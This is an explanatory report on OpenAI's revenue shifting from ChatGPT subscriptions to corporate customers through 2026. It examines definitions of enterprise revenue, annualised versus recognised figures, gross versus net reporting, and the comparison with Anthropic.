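# OpenAI's shift from ChatGPT subscriptions to corporate customers as its main source of revenue

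## What counts as corporate revenue, and how OpenAI's sales are measured

Greg Brockman, president and co-founder of OpenAI, the American company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT, said publicly on 4 November 2026 that more than half of the company's revenue comes from corporate customers. *OpenAI企业收入过半，2027年将做好上市准备* (吕, 2026), a short item from the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reported his statement.

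OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022 as a research preview, then began charging individuals for a better version, and later sold subscriptions to workplaces. A corporate majority would mean that the company behind the best-known consumer product in AI now earns most of its revenue from other companies. Outsiders cannot easily check this, because OpenAI is privately held and does not publish full accounts or a rule for sorting its sales into corporate and consumer. Six days after Brockman spoke, Sarah Friar, the chief financial officer, put the split at half and half, according to *OpenAI第三季度营收预计增长50%，达到100亿美元* (杨, 2026), which retells a Wall Street Journal report. With the two sides that close, classifying a few products differently can change which is larger.

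Corporate revenue, usually called enterprise revenue, is what OpenAI earns from businesses and other organisations. Consumer revenue is what it earns from individuals, mainly through ChatGPT subscriptions. The enterprise share is enterprise revenue divided by total revenue over the same period.

### What OpenAI sells, and to whom

The company's own inventory of its income dates from January 2026, when Friar (2026), in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, listed subscriptions for consumers and for teams, charges that rise with use, and a free version of ChatGPT that advertising and commerce support. Sorted by who pays, the main lines look like this:

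| Product | Who pays, and how | Side of the split |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Go, Plus and Pro | One person, by monthly fee | Consumer |
| Advertising in ChatGPT | Advertisers | No published rule |
| ChatGPT Business and Enterprise | An employer, for each employee with access | Enterprise |
| Codex, a coding agent | Individuals within a ChatGPT plan; companies by employee or by use | Follows the plan |
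| API | Developers and companies, by use | Enterprise, with some doubt about lone developers |
| Models sold through other companies' clouds | A company pays the cloud provider, which passes on a share | Enterprise |

The basic unit of business sales is the seat, meaning one employee's paid access. In mid-2026, OpenAI's *Pricing* listed the Business plan at a price per user for two or more users, while Enterprise customers negotiated a price with the sales team. Customers on either plan could buy credits for extra use, so revenue per seat is not fixed.

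OpenAI offers Codex, which carries out multi-step software tasks, to both consumers and businesses. Free users get a little of it, Plus subscribers more, and Pro subscribers the most. Development teams can also buy Codex on its own and pay for what they use instead of a seat fee. OpenAI's *Next phase of enterprise AI* names GitHub and Notion among the customers building multi-agent systems to do engineering work.

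The API is the interface that lets other companies' software use OpenAI's models. OpenAI usually charges for it by the token, a piece of text that is often only part of a word. A company can also use the models through a cloud provider, a firm such as Amazon or Google that rents out computing power.

### Sales that could fall on either side

OpenAI's *1 million business customers* (2025) comes closest to an official definition. It counts "all organizations that actively pay OpenAI for business use", through ChatGPT's workplace plans or directly through the developer platform. The payer must be an organisation and the purpose must be business. This defines customers but does not establish how OpenAI classifies its revenue.

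A freelance designer who uses ChatGPT all day for clients meets the second test but arguably fails the first. The standard Business plan requires at least two users, so a designer working alone will probably buy Plus or Pro. OpenAI presumably counts that money as consumer revenue, although all of the use is for work. The same goes for an employee who pays for Plus and claims it back as an expense.

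A related problem is that small firms can move from consumer to enterprise revenue without anyone new using ChatGPT. Five architects with Plus accounts look like consumers, but if they switch to five Business seats, their payments count as enterprise revenue. OpenAI encourages this kind of move and describes its ability to connect personal and professional use as one of its biggest advantages. Some of any rise in the enterprise share could therefore come from existing customers changing plans, but nobody outside the company can tell how much.

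Start-ups can also be hard to classify, because their payments may count as corporate revenue while depending indirectly on consumer spending. A company that builds a language-learning app on the API is a corporate customer because it is an organisation paying for business use, but its own income may come entirely from individual learners. It is still reasonable to call its payments enterprise revenue. A lone programmer with an API account and no company is even harder to classify.

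Advertising is the hardest revenue to classify. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Go* announced plans to test advertisements in the free version and in Go, the cheapest paid plan, and promised to keep them out of Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise. The ads would be shown to individuals using a consumer product, but most of the advertisers paying for them would presumably be businesses. The revenue would therefore count as enterprise if classified by who pays, but as consumer if classified by the product that earned it. The closest hint of how OpenAI classifies it is a Fortune article, *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026), which treats advertising as separate from the enterprise business. That is the journalist's grouping, and OpenAI's books may differ.

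When the enterprise share is close to half of revenue, the treatment of advertising could determine which side of half it falls on. In a hypothetical case, out of every $100 in revenue, companies pay $49 for seats and use, individuals pay $47 for subscriptions, and advertisers pay $4. The enterprise share is 49% if advertising counts as consumer revenue, 51% if advertising is left out of the total, and 53% if advertisers count as corporate customers.

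### Recognised and annualised revenue

A second difficulty is that two different numbers are called revenue. Recognised revenue is what a company books for a period that has ended, such as a quarter. If a customer pays $240 in advance for a year's subscription, the company books $20 each month as it provides the service.

Annualised revenue, also called the run rate or ARR, is recent sales scaled up to a full year. KSL's *OpenAI's September annualized revenue nears $50 billion, less than previously indicated*, a Reuters report, says this often means multiplying one month's revenue by 12, and that analysts think the measure is sometimes misleading. Forlini notes that the starting period can be a quarter, a month or even a single day.

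OpenAI reportedly calculates its annualized revenue by adding the money from active subscriptions to a full-year projection of customers' product use, based on their recent use. This is more elaborate than multiplying one month's revenue by 12. The account comes from *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026), which draws on the Wall Street Journal. OpenAI declined to explain its method to Fortune, so the description is second-hand and leaves out details such as how many days of use go into the projection.

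If it is right, the subscription part of the figure is more reliable than the usage part, since most people who paid last month will pay again. But if a software firm runs Codex day and night in September to finish a project, its spending that month is counted as if it would continue all year. Because companies buy most of OpenAI's usage-priced services, the usage part, which is a forecast, probably comes mainly from enterprise customers.

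Recognised and annualised revenue can differ widely, as they did in the third quarter of 2026. OpenAI's recognised revenue for the quarter was $10 billion, according to *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (The Straits Times, 2026), a Bloomberg report. Four such quarters would total $40 billion. But *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) reported that OpenAI had told investors its annualised revenue was roughly $50 billion at the end of September.

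Both figures can be true because sales were rising within the quarter. An annual pace of $50 billion is about $4.2 billion a month, while the quarter averaged $3.3 billion a month. By this calculation, September's sales were well above July's.

As a rough check, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*, for the news site Axios, that the run rate had grown by more than 70% since the quarter began. Growth of 70% to $50 billion implies a run rate of about $29 billion at the start of the quarter. A steady climb from $29 billion to $50 billion averages just under $40 billion a year, or about $10 billion for three months. The figures are consistent, but the check is inexact because the Axios percentage described a total that counted partner sales differently.

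Friar's essay describes OpenAI's revenue growing tenfold between 2023 and 2025, from $2 billion to $6 billion and then to more than $20 billion. These figures are annualised, but they are easily mistaken for sales over a full year. The last one overstates OpenAI's sales for 2025, because a fast-growing company brings in revenue at a higher rate at the end of the year than it does on average.

The same gap affects the corporate share of revenue. When corporate sales grow faster than subscriptions, their share is higher at the end of a quarter than over the quarter as a whole. Corporate sales could therefore be over half of revenue in September but not for July to September as a whole.

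### Gross and net reporting

Sales through a reseller also raise the question of how much of the customer's payment counts as revenue. If a bank buys $100 of AI use through its cloud provider, the provider might keep $20 and pass $80 to the AI company. Under gross reporting, the AI company books $100 of revenue and lists the $20 as an expense. Under net reporting, it books $80 of revenue and leaves out the $20 expense. It receives $80 and earns the same profit either way.

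Accounting rules limit companies' discretion over how they report sales made through partners. The accounting professor Francine McKenna told Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, that the treatment depends on how a company views its role in the sale, including who controls the customer relationship and who is responsible for delivering the product. Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival and the maker of the Claude models, reports such sales gross, while OpenAI books only its own share of certain partner sales. Both companies follow American accounting standards, according to Mills.

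Reuters, in the report that KSL carried, goes further, saying that OpenAI leaves out revenue from cloud partners' sales. Axios's account is more plausible because a company that receives a cut of a sale would normally have to book it. Since the customers on those clouds are mostly companies, net reporting lowers OpenAI's enterprise share as well as its total revenue.

### How the figures reach the public

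Some of the evidence, including Brockman's statement of 4 November and Friar's essay, comes from executives speaking or writing under their own names, so it is clear that the company made these claims. But executives can choose when to make a claim and which measure and period to use, without defining either. OpenAI had reason to make flattering choices, because it was raising money in November at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to The Straits Times, and preparing for a stock market listing in 2027.

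Calls with investors produce more detail. The $10 billion quarter became public through a call OpenAI held on 10 November, with Brockman and Friar among the speakers. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* was the first report, and it relied on one person familiar with the matter. Bloomberg followed, also citing one anonymous person in the text that The Straits Times carried. The two reports may well share a source, so they do not count as two confirmations. OpenAI declined to comment. Giving investors false numbers carries serious legal risk, so OpenAI is unlikely to have invented the figure and more likely to have presented it selectively.

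A leaked revenue figure can be accurate but misleading if the accounting method is left out. On 29 September Mills reported, from sources familiar with OpenAI's finances, that the company's annualised revenue was close to $70 billion. Nine days later Mills reported that it was $50 billion, the figure under OpenAI's usual method. The higher figure had come from information shared with investors. It was an attempt to restate OpenAI's sales using Anthropic's gross method, for investors who wanted a like-for-like comparison, but that explanation was missing by the time the number reached the press.

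Leaked documents are generally better evidence than a person's memory of a call, because they tend to contain several figures that must be consistent with one another. Dina reports two figures from documents on the third quarter seen by The Wall Street Journal: an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, which leaves out some costs, and an adjusted operating margin of -109%, which is that loss as a percentage of revenue. Dividing the loss by the margin gives revenue of $10.0 billion, the same figure reported in anonymous accounts of the investor call. For the second quarter, a loss of $10.1 billion and a margin of -150% give $6.7 billion, which also matches the revenue reported at the time. The third-quarter total is therefore about as reliable as an unpublished figure can be. No comparable check exists for the enterprise share, which rests on what executives have said.

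Anthropic's figures are now more reliable. It disclosed third-quarter revenue of $16.96 billion in the filing for its stock market listing, and a company is legally responsible for what it says in such a filing. OpenAI will have to submit one before it can list.

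## From late 2022 to June 2026: a subscription business turns to companies

OpenAI had very little revenue when it released ChatGPT in November 2022. It took in $28 million that year and lost around $540 million, according to figures from The Information cited in *ChatGPT creator OpenAI is reportedly earning $80 million a month* (Taylor, 2023). The chatbot was free at first, but in December 2022 Sam Altman, the chief executive, called its computing costs "eye-watering" and said OpenAI would have to make money from it somehow.

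Early in 2023 the company began selling a better version for $20 a month. By August its monthly revenue was about $80 million, nearly three times what it had made in all of 2022. Annualised revenue reached $1.6 billion by the end of the year, with ChatGPT leading the growth, according to The Bend Bulletin's *Despite drama, ChatGPT maker OpenAI is growing revenue at a rapid pace* (2024). Friar later gave a figure of $2 billion for 2023, which is a quarter higher, perhaps because of rounding or a different way of counting.

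OpenAI also sold to companies during this period. Developers were already paying for the API, and in August 2023 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Enterprise, which had stronger security and privacy features. Early users included Canva, Estée Lauder and PwC. OpenAI added a version for smaller teams in January 2024 and one for education in May 2024, according to PYMNTS's *Consumer Subscriptions Account for 75% of OpenAI’s Revenue*.

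OpenAI said at the launch that teams in over 80% of Fortune 500 companies had adopted ChatGPT. The corporate version was new, so most of these employees were presumably using free or personal accounts, and anything they paid was consumer revenue.

### The split between consumers and companies up to 2025

The first detailed breakdown of OpenAI's revenue comes from documents the company showed to potential investors in September 2024. *OpenAI projects its revenue to increase to $11.6 billion next year* (Isaac and Griffith, 2024) reported that the company expected sales of $3.7 billion in 2024. ChatGPT would bring in $2.7 billion, up from $700 million in 2023, and other businesses using OpenAI's technology would pay the remaining $1 billion. About 10 million people were paying $20 a month for ChatGPT, or $200 million a month in total, which was two-thirds of what OpenAI took in during August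 2024.

On these figures, ChatGPT accounted for 73% of revenue. The consumer share should have been a little lower, because the ChatGPT total presumably included workplace plans. Yet a month later Friar told Bloomberg that roughly 75% of the business came from consumer subscriptions (Ghaffary and Ludlow, 2024, *OpenAI's 75% of revenue comes from paying consumers*). The mismatch is small, and Friar was speaking in round numbers. Companies probably supplied about a quarter of revenue in 2024.

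OpenAI had 1 million paying business users in September 2024 and 3 million by June 2025, when its annualised revenue reached $10 billion, according to a CNBC report quoted by Willison. The $10 billion excluded licensing revenue from Microsoft and large one-time deals. In October 2025 the Financial Times put annualised revenue at about $13 billion, with 70% coming from consumer use of ChatGPT, according to a summary by OODA Loop.

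| Year | Revenue booked for the year | Annualised revenue near year-end | Consumer and enterprise shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $28 million | No figure | No figure |
| 2023 | $700 million from ChatGPT alone | $1.6 billion to $2 billion | No reliable figure |
| 2024 | $3.7 billion | $5.5 billion to $6 billion | About 75% and 25% in October |
| 2025 | $13.07 billion | $20 billion to $21.4 billion | About 70% and 30% in October; 60% and 40% by January 2026 |

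The booked totals for 2024 and 2025 are unusually reliable for a private company. They come from audited accounts that were leaked to the writer Ed Zitron and independently verified by the Financial Times. Zitron's article, *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, does not split the totals between consumers and companies.

Friar gave a newer split at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, when CNBC asked about Anthropic's reliance on business customers. Friar said OpenAI's split had been 70/30 in favour of consumers and was now 60/40, and predicted it would be closer to 50/50 by the end of the year. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, quotes the exchange. Friar dated the 70/30 split to "the end of last year, sitting right here", which probably means the previous Davos meeting, in January 2025.

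If the Financial Times was right that consumers still supplied 70% of revenue in October, nearly all of the shift toward companies came in the last months of 2025. Enterprise revenue would have risen from an annual pace of about $3.9 billion to $8.6 billion, while consumer revenue rose from $9.1 billion to $12.8 billion. A doubling that fast is possible, but the shares are rounded, so the consumer share could have fallen only from 67% to 62%.

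At 30% to 40% of revenue, companies paid OpenAI roughly $4 billion to $5 billion in 2025, up from about $0.9 billion in 2024. Consumer revenue roughly tripled over the same period, so enterprise revenue was already growing faster before OpenAI reorganised itself around corporate customers.

Some of that money came from OpenAI's own investors. Zitron reports that SoftBank, the Japanese investment group, paid OpenAI $867 million in 2025 and Microsoft paid $303 million. If OpenAI booked both amounts as sales, they made up 9% of its revenue and between 22% and 30% of its enterprise revenue. Purchases by investors are weaker evidence of demand than purchases by unrelated companies.

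### Why corporate buyers went to Anthropic

By late 2025 many companies preferred Anthropic to OpenAI. A Fortune profile of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described Claude as the model businesses seemed to like best and said that by some measures the company had passed OpenAI and Google in enterprise use.

The Information, in a passage that Parekh quotes, reported that some large customers saw Anthropic as the go-to provider for companies, in large part because it had not aggressively pursued consumer features. Amodei said Anthropic's business was 80% enterprise and 20% consumer, and argued that companies were a more reliable source of revenue. Meanwhile, OpenAI was seeking revenue from a video generator, shopping tools, and government and business contracts.

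Computing power may also have mattered. In her January essay, Friar calls it the scarcest resource in AI, and OpenAI has to share it between paying companies and the hundreds of millions of people who use ChatGPT for free. A supplier with fewer free users can reserve more capacity for businesses. But none of the customers quoted gave this as a reason.

This preference produced the most visible sales in coding. Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent, the counterpart of OpenAI's Codex. According to an article on the investor site Webull, its annualised revenue reached $1 billion within half a year and $2.5 billion by February 2026, and it accounts for about 4% of the public code contributed to GitHub, a site for storing and sharing software.

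Programming suits this kind of product because a company can check the work by running the software, so it can hand over a task without trusting the agent completely. An agent that reads a large program, changes it, tests the result and tries again also uses far more tokens than someone asking a chatbot a question, so one busy programmer can bring in as much revenue as many ordinary subscribers.

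Webull calls Claude Code the core driver of Anthropic's growth. This is plausible, but Claude Code's direct sales were less than 30% of Anthropic's revenue, since the annualised total was already $9 billion at the end of 2025 and rising fast. Coding's total share is probably higher, because programmers can also use Claude through other companies' tools, whose makers pay for the API.

OpenAI still had a slightly larger enterprise business than Anthropic at the start of 2026. Based on the share of revenue that each company attributed to enterprise customers in January, OpenAI's enterprise revenue was running at about $8.6 billion a year and Anthropic's at $7.2 billion. The Information had also judged OpenAI's enterprise business to be larger because so many firms paid for ChatGPT as well as the API, even though Anthropic had projected higher API sales to businesses for 2025.

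OpenAI soon lost its lead in corporate revenue. Anthropic booked $4.73 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and 80% of that would be $3.8 billion. OpenAI booked $5.7 billion, and a little over 40% of that is about $2.4 billion. Anthropic reports sales through cloud partners gross, which inflates the difference, but a gap of more than 50% is hard to attribute to accounting alone.

### Frontier, the consulting firms and a new revenue chief

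OpenAI developed its response in the first three months of 2026. In the essay, Friar named practical adoption as the priority for the year, which meant closing the gap between what the models could do and what customers used them for. Denise Dresser, who had made a career of selling technology to large organisations, started as chief revenue officer at about the same time and met hundreds of customers in the first 90 days.

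The main new product was Frontier, a platform for building, running and managing AI agents across all of a company's departments. Dresser (2026) wrote in *The next phase of enterprise AI* that customers were tired of separate AI tools that could not work together. Frontier connects agents to a company's internal systems and to outside data, and sets each agent's permissions.

An insurer, for instance, might want an agent to read a claim in one system, check the policy in another and prepare a payment in a third. An agent built into the claims software could do only the first step. With Frontier, one agent could in principle do all three, within limits the insurer sets. Dresser named Oracle, State Farm and Uber as customers but gave no sales figures for the platform.

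Connecting agents to decades-old company systems takes a lot of labour, so OpenAI recruited McKinsey, Boston Consulting Group, Accenture and Capgemini to help, in what it called the Frontier Alliances. RTÉ's *OpenAI tops $25 billion in annualised revenue* says the aim was to move clients from pilot projects to full use. OpenAI was also building a system with Amazon's cloud division that lets agents remember earlier work, which matters for jobs that last days.

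The other half of the plan used ChatGPT's popularity. OpenAI intended to combine ChatGPT, Codex and web browsing in a single application, which it called a superapp. Dresser argued that because 900 million people already used ChatGPT every week, employees would need little training and companies could introduce agents faster. Anthropic had no consumer audience of that size. But the argument works best for general office tasks, because a software team choosing between Codex and Claude Code cares more about which one writes better code.

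### The forecast of parity

In a note on OpenAI's website on 8 April 2026, Dresser wrote that enterprise "now makes up more than 40% of our revenue" and would match consumer revenue by the end of the year. OpenAI's total annualised revenue was about $25 billion at the end of February, up 17% in two months, according to The Information.

OpenAI (2026) had already given this share and forecast in almost identical words on 31 March, when it announced that it had raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion. In January, Friar had put the share at 40% and forecast a roughly even split by December. "More than 40%" could mean 41% or 46%, but if the share had risen much in those three months, OpenAI would probably have published the higher number while it was trying to attract investors and customers.

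With revenue of $25 billion a year, a 60/40 split means $15 billion from consumers and $10 billion from companies. To meet the target of matching consumer revenue by December, enterprise revenue had to grow by 50% if consumer revenue stayed flat, or by 80% if consumer revenue grew by 20%.

OpenAI's plans for subscriptions suggest that its subscription business might well grow slowly. Muppidi reported in *OpenAI Sees $8 ChatGPT Driving Consumer Subscribers to 122 Million This Year* that the company expected Go to draw in new users and replace many $20 subscriptions. According to AllMind AI's *OpenAI Disputes Growth Worries Amid Subscription Changes*, OpenAI forecast 112 million Go subscribers and an 80% fall in Plus subscribers, to about 9 million.

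A fall of 80% to 9 million implies about 45 million Plus subscribers beforehand. At $20 each, they would pay $900 million a month. After the change, 112 million people paying $8 and 9 million paying $20 would bring in about $1.08 billion a month. Subscribers would more than double, but revenue from the two plans would rise by only a fifth. This estimate leaves out the more expensive Pro plan, regional prices and advertising, but it shows why OpenAI needed companies to supply much of its growth.

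Advertising was still too small to affect the split. In March, OpenAI said its test programme was bringing in just over $100 million a year, less than half a percent of revenue. The company listed it among its consumer results, next to subscriber numbers. This suggests more directly than Fortune's grouping does that OpenAI counts advertising as consumer revenue.

Dresser also reported that Codex had reached 3 million weekly users. Eight days earlier, OpenAI had reported "over 2 million" and growth of more than 70% a month. At that rate, 2 million users would have become about 2.3 million in eight days, so the March figure was probably out of date or rounded down heavily. The user count is a poor measure of enterprise revenue because it includes people on free and personal plans.

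The enterprise share of revenue passed the consumer share well before December. Friar told shareholders in August that it already had, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI CFO tells shareholders enterprise revenue has overtaken ChatGPT*. Little in the results for the spring suggested this would happen.

### A slow second quarter

OpenAI's revenue rose by 18% in the second quarter of 2026, from $5.7 billion to $6.7 billion. The Wall Street Journal obtained the figures, which OpenAI had given investors, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI’s Second-Quarter Sales Show Tepid Growth Compared With Anthropic*. OpenAI had been almost $1 billion ahead of Anthropic in the first quarter, but Anthropic's revenue more than doubled in the second, to $11.6 billion. It was the first time Anthropic's quarterly revenue had exceeded OpenAI's, as The Next Web's *Anthropic’s revenue passed OpenAI’s for the first time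 last quarter* noted. Anthropic also made a small operating profit, while OpenAI's losses grew.

The comparison somewhat favours Anthropic because it reports revenue gross. Counting OpenAI's partner sales the same way raised its annualised revenue for September by about 40%. Adding 40% to OpenAI's second-quarter revenue gives $9.4 billion, still well short of Anthropic's total. That estimate may be too high, because partner sales could have been a smaller part of OpenAI's business in the spring.

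Growth of 18% a quarter would almost double revenue in a year, which is exceptional for a business of this size, but it was slow by OpenAI's standards. The research group Epoch AI had estimated that the company's annualised revenue was multiplying by 3.4 each year, or growing about 36% a quarter. Revenue in the second quarter averaged $2.2 billion a month, or $27 billion a year, not much above the $25 billion annual pace reported for February.

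Anthropic's annualised revenue passed OpenAI's sooner than observers had expected. Epoch AI's central estimate was that this would happen in August 2026, at about $43 billion, with a range from February 2026 to April 2027. By May, Anthropic was already at about $45 billion and OpenAI was only a little above $30 billion. Digital Today, citing a report by The Information, suggested that the gap could widen by the end of the year.

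Investors also valued Anthropic more highly than OpenAI. In June, Garfinkle (2026), in *OpenAI’s balance sheet remains the most mysterious—and consequential—in business*, put Anthropic's valuation at $965 billion, while OpenAI had last raised money at $852 billion. Garfinkle thought OpenAI might soon list on the stock market, but wondered what it would tell ordinary investors about whether its business could last.

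The second-quarter figures disappointed some shareholders, who had hoped to see OpenAI catching up. Their expectations came partly from OpenAI itself, which had told investors in February that its revenue would exceed $280 billion in 2030 (Ghaffary, 2026, *OpenAI forecasts its revenue will top $280 billion in 2030*). Reaching that from $13 billion in 2025 requires growth of about 85% a year for five years. OpenAI was growing slightly faster than that in the spring, but fast-growing companies usually slow down as they get larger, so it needed to be growing much faster this early.

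OpenAI's reported target for 2026 was less demanding. AllMind AI's summary gives a forecast of $30 billion, apparently for 2026, and OpenAI had booked $12.4 billion by the end of June. Two more quarters of 18% growth would have brought the year's total to about $29.6 billion, close to the forecast. However, the same summary mentions reports that OpenAI had missed several internal targets. The company disputed concerns about its growth and said it was "firing on all cylinders".

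Brockman was blunter in November, when he said the first half of the year had been quite difficult. 吕, who reported the remark in Chinese, gave two reasons: OpenAI had trailed Anthropic in the enterprise market, and Codex had attracted limited attention. The sales figures support Brockman's description, although an executive announcing a recovery has some reason to make the preceding months sound bad. The point about Codex is harder to reconcile with its 3 million weekly users in April, unless much of that use was bringing in little extra money.

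## August and September 2026: enterprise revenue passes consumer revenue

OpenAI's growth picked up in July. On 29 July, Friar told an all-staff meeting that July's annualised revenue was higher than the second quarter's, according to 财联社's *OpenAI首席财务官“放暖风* (2026), a Chinese news report. That would be true of almost any growing company, so the report may have translated the remark imprecisely. Friar may have meant that OpenAI added more annualised revenue in July than in the whole second quarter. Later figures are consistent with that reading, as they imply an increase of more than $5 billion in July, against about $3 billion from the end of February to the end of June.

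On 14 August, Friar told shareholders that enterprise revenue had overtaken consumer revenue. IT之家's *7月环比增32%，弗莱尔称OpenAI企业业务收入已超消费者业务* (2026), a Chinese summary of CNBC's report on the meeting, reports Friar as saying that most of the company's revenue now came from corporate customers. The Next Web, citing a person who was there, reports that Friar also said OpenAI began the year at 60-40 and that enterprise "has accelerated much faster than expected". Brockman's statement in November repeated what Friar had told shareholders.

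In January, Friar expected enterprise and consumer revenue to be about equal by December, so the change came more than four months early. CNBC saw the presentation, but neither account gives the enterprise share or the period it covers. Friar also had reason to stress good news, because the weak second-quarter results became public a few days later.

If advertising is counted separately from consumer and enterprise revenue, enterprise could pass consumer without exceeding half of the total. The Next Web reported that advertising was approaching $1 billion a year, or about 2.5% of a $40 billion total. But according to IT之家, Friar said that enterprise customers bring in most of the revenue.

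Bloomberg reported on the day of the meeting that annualised revenue had passed $40 billion, and CNBC gave the same figure. The Next Web called this roughly double the level of a year earlier, but it was about three times the level reported as late as October 2025. According to 智东西's *OpenAI被曝ARR破2000亿，官宣首席营收官再换帅* (2026), which retells Bloomberg's report, revenue had doubled since the end of 2025.

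### A change of revenue chief

Dresser, who had built the enterprise sales team, left the day before the meeting after about eight months as chief revenue officer. Brad Lightcap, a longtime chief operating officer who had moved to special projects in April, announced his departure the same week.

OpenAI (2026) named Dali Rajic as Dresser's successor on 13 August. Rajic had been president and chief operating officer of Wiz, a cybersecurity company owned by Google. Brockman thanked Dresser at the shareholder meeting for laying the foundation for the enterprise business, and later told CNBC that such departures were not very unusual. None of the reports connects Dresser's exit with poor sales.

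The same announcement said that more than two million businesses used OpenAI's products, twice as many as a year earlier. Enterprise revenue had grown much faster, from an annual rate of roughly $3.9 billion in October 2025 to about $20 billion in August, so the average business was paying at least two and a half times as much. Companies were spending more on new models, Codex and a workplace agent called ChatGPT Work, even as OpenAI cut prices.

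### What the July growth figures measure

Reports of the shareholder meeting disagree about revenue growth in July. IT之家 says consumer revenue rose by 20% from June and enterprise revenue by 32%. The Next Web says total revenue rose by 20% and revenue from "business customers" by 32%.

OpenAI's finance chief, Friar, told a Goldman Sachs conference that the company's total annualised revenue grew by 20% from June to July and its enterprise business by 32%, according to 杨 in *OpenAI企业业务“势头强劲”， CFO：7月环比增长32%*. 智东西 reports that an internal memo obtained by Bloomberg put total growth at more than 20% and enterprise growth at 32%. Friar's statement and the memo are better evidence than a summary of someone else's description of a slide, so the 20% almost certainly refers to total revenue.

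The 32% must also refer to revenue, despite The Next Web's wording. If the number of businesses doubled in a year, it grew by about 6% a month on average. A 32% jump in one month would have been extraordinary, and OpenAI would surely have publicized it.

The two readings imply different sizes for the enterprise business in June. Let total annualised revenue in June be 1, and let *e* be the enterprise share.

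- If **consumer** revenue grew by 20%, July's enterprise revenue was 1.32*e* and its consumer revenue 1.20(1 − *e*). Enterprise was ahead if *e* was more than 1.20/2.52, or 47.6%.
- If **total** revenue grew by 20%, July's total was 1.20 and half of it was 0.60. Enterprise was ahead if 1.32*e* was more than 0.60, which requires *e* to be above 45.5%.

In the second case, for every $100 of revenue in June, $45.50 came from companies and $54.50 from consumers. A month later, that $100 had grown to $120, with about $60 from each group. Consumer revenue therefore grew by about 10%, half as fast as IT之家's version suggests.

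An enterprise share of 45.5% in June is plausible, but it would mean that consumer revenue barely grew in the spring. OpenAI told investors that its annualised revenue rose by 77% over the third quarter to nearly $50 billion, according to *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower* (Wheatley, 2026). That implies about $28 billion at the end of June. If the enterprise share rose from 41% in February, when the total was $25 billion, to 45.5% in June, enterprise revenue grew by about a quarter over those four months and consumer revenue by 4%. Slow consumer growth would fit OpenAI's expectation that many subscribers would move from the $20 plan to the $8 one. With a June share of 47.6%, consumer revenue would not have grown.

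Friar's statement would be true even if enterprise revenue passed half of the total only in August, since the meeting was in the middle of that month. On 19 August, Friar showed staff a slide with total annualised revenue up 35% and enterprise up 50% since the quarter began, according to 龙 in *业绩暴雷后紧急“灭火”，OpenAI CFO全员会表态：Q3 ARR已增35%，2027年或更早上市*. With that growth, a June share of just over 45% would have been enough to put enterprise above half. This hardly changes the result, which points to a very small lead in August.

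### From $70 billion to $50 billion

On 29 September Mills reported that annualised revenue was close to $70 billion, and Reuters and others published similar figures. On 8 October the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had told investors it was approaching $50 billion. Many investors took this as a correction of the earlier figures. The Nasdaq index fell by 1.25% that day, and shares in Oracle, which has large contracts with OpenAI, fell by 5.5%.

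Reports disagree about who produced the higher figure. Reuters, in the article KSL carried, said OpenAI had indicated the figure to investors at a separate event. *OpenAI revenue gap came from ‘OpenAI’s own investors’* (Dina, 2026) collects other accounts. A source told CNN that the figure did not come from OpenAI, and the Financial Times attributed it to investors who wanted a comparison with Anthropic. The Information traced it to one unnamed investor, who made an estimate after Friar said annualised revenue had grown by 70% between the end of June and the end of September.

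These accounts could all be roughly right if Friar gave investors a growth rate and one of them used it to calculate a dollar figure. Reuters's source might then say OpenAI had indicated that figure, while CNN's source could truthfully deny that the company had supplied it.

In October, Mills attributed the higher figure to counting partner sales gross, as Anthropic does. Wheatley's source said the same. But adding back the cloud companies' commissions could not alone produce a $20 billion difference. Anthropic pays its cloud partners about 16% of the revenue it earns through them, according to Reuters. At that rate, $20 billion in commissions would require $125 billion in sales, far more than OpenAI's total sales.

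The gross figure could be that high only if it included the full price of sales that brought OpenAI little or no money. It might include Microsoft's sales of OpenAI models, because OpenAI stopped receiving a share of them around April, according to Dina. It is doubtful that Anthropic's method would allow OpenAI to count those sales, since a company can't normally book revenue from a sale it has no part in.

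A simpler explanation is that the investor applied Friar's growth rate to the wrong starting point. The last total in the press was August's $40 billion, and 70% growth on that gives $68 billion, the figure Wheatley quotes. But Friar's 70% was measured from the end of June, when the growth rate implies annualised revenue of about $29 billion, and 70% growth on that gives $50 billion. No source reports that the investor made this mistake, and the match may be a coincidence, but the explanation closely fits The Information's account.

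The $70 billion figure was an outside estimate, perhaps with partner sales added, that reached the public as if it were OpenAI's own. The drop to $50 billion therefore did not mean that sales had fallen or that OpenAI had corrected its accounts. OpenAI shares some of the blame for the confusion because it did not dispute the earlier reports, according to The Information.

A day after the lower figure appeared, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI expected annualised revenue of $70 billion or more by the end of the year. OpenAI had shared this forecast with investors during talks over new funding. The forecast matched the disputed higher figure for September, but it presumably used OpenAI's own method, because under the method behind the higher figure it would have meant almost no growth in three months. An increase from $50 billion to $70 billion would be 40% growth in a quarter, a little over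 half the third quarter's rate. People familiar with the forecast told Bloomberg that most of the increase would come from enterprise.

### Testing the totals against a $10 billion quarter

In a November interview, Friar gave third-quarter revenue as $10 billion and annualised revenue as about $50 billion, according to 财联社's *OpenAI三季度营收环比增近50%至100亿美元* (2026). The growth rates OpenAI disclosed during the quarter allow a month-by-month check of these figures.

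| Date in 2026 | Growth in total since June | Growth in enterprise since June | Implied total, annualised | Implied enterprise share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of June | – | – | $28 billion | 45.5% |
| End of July | 20% | 32% | $34 billion | 50% |
| 19 August | 35% | 50% | $38 billion | 50.5% |
| End of September | 77% | 107% | $50 billion | 53% |

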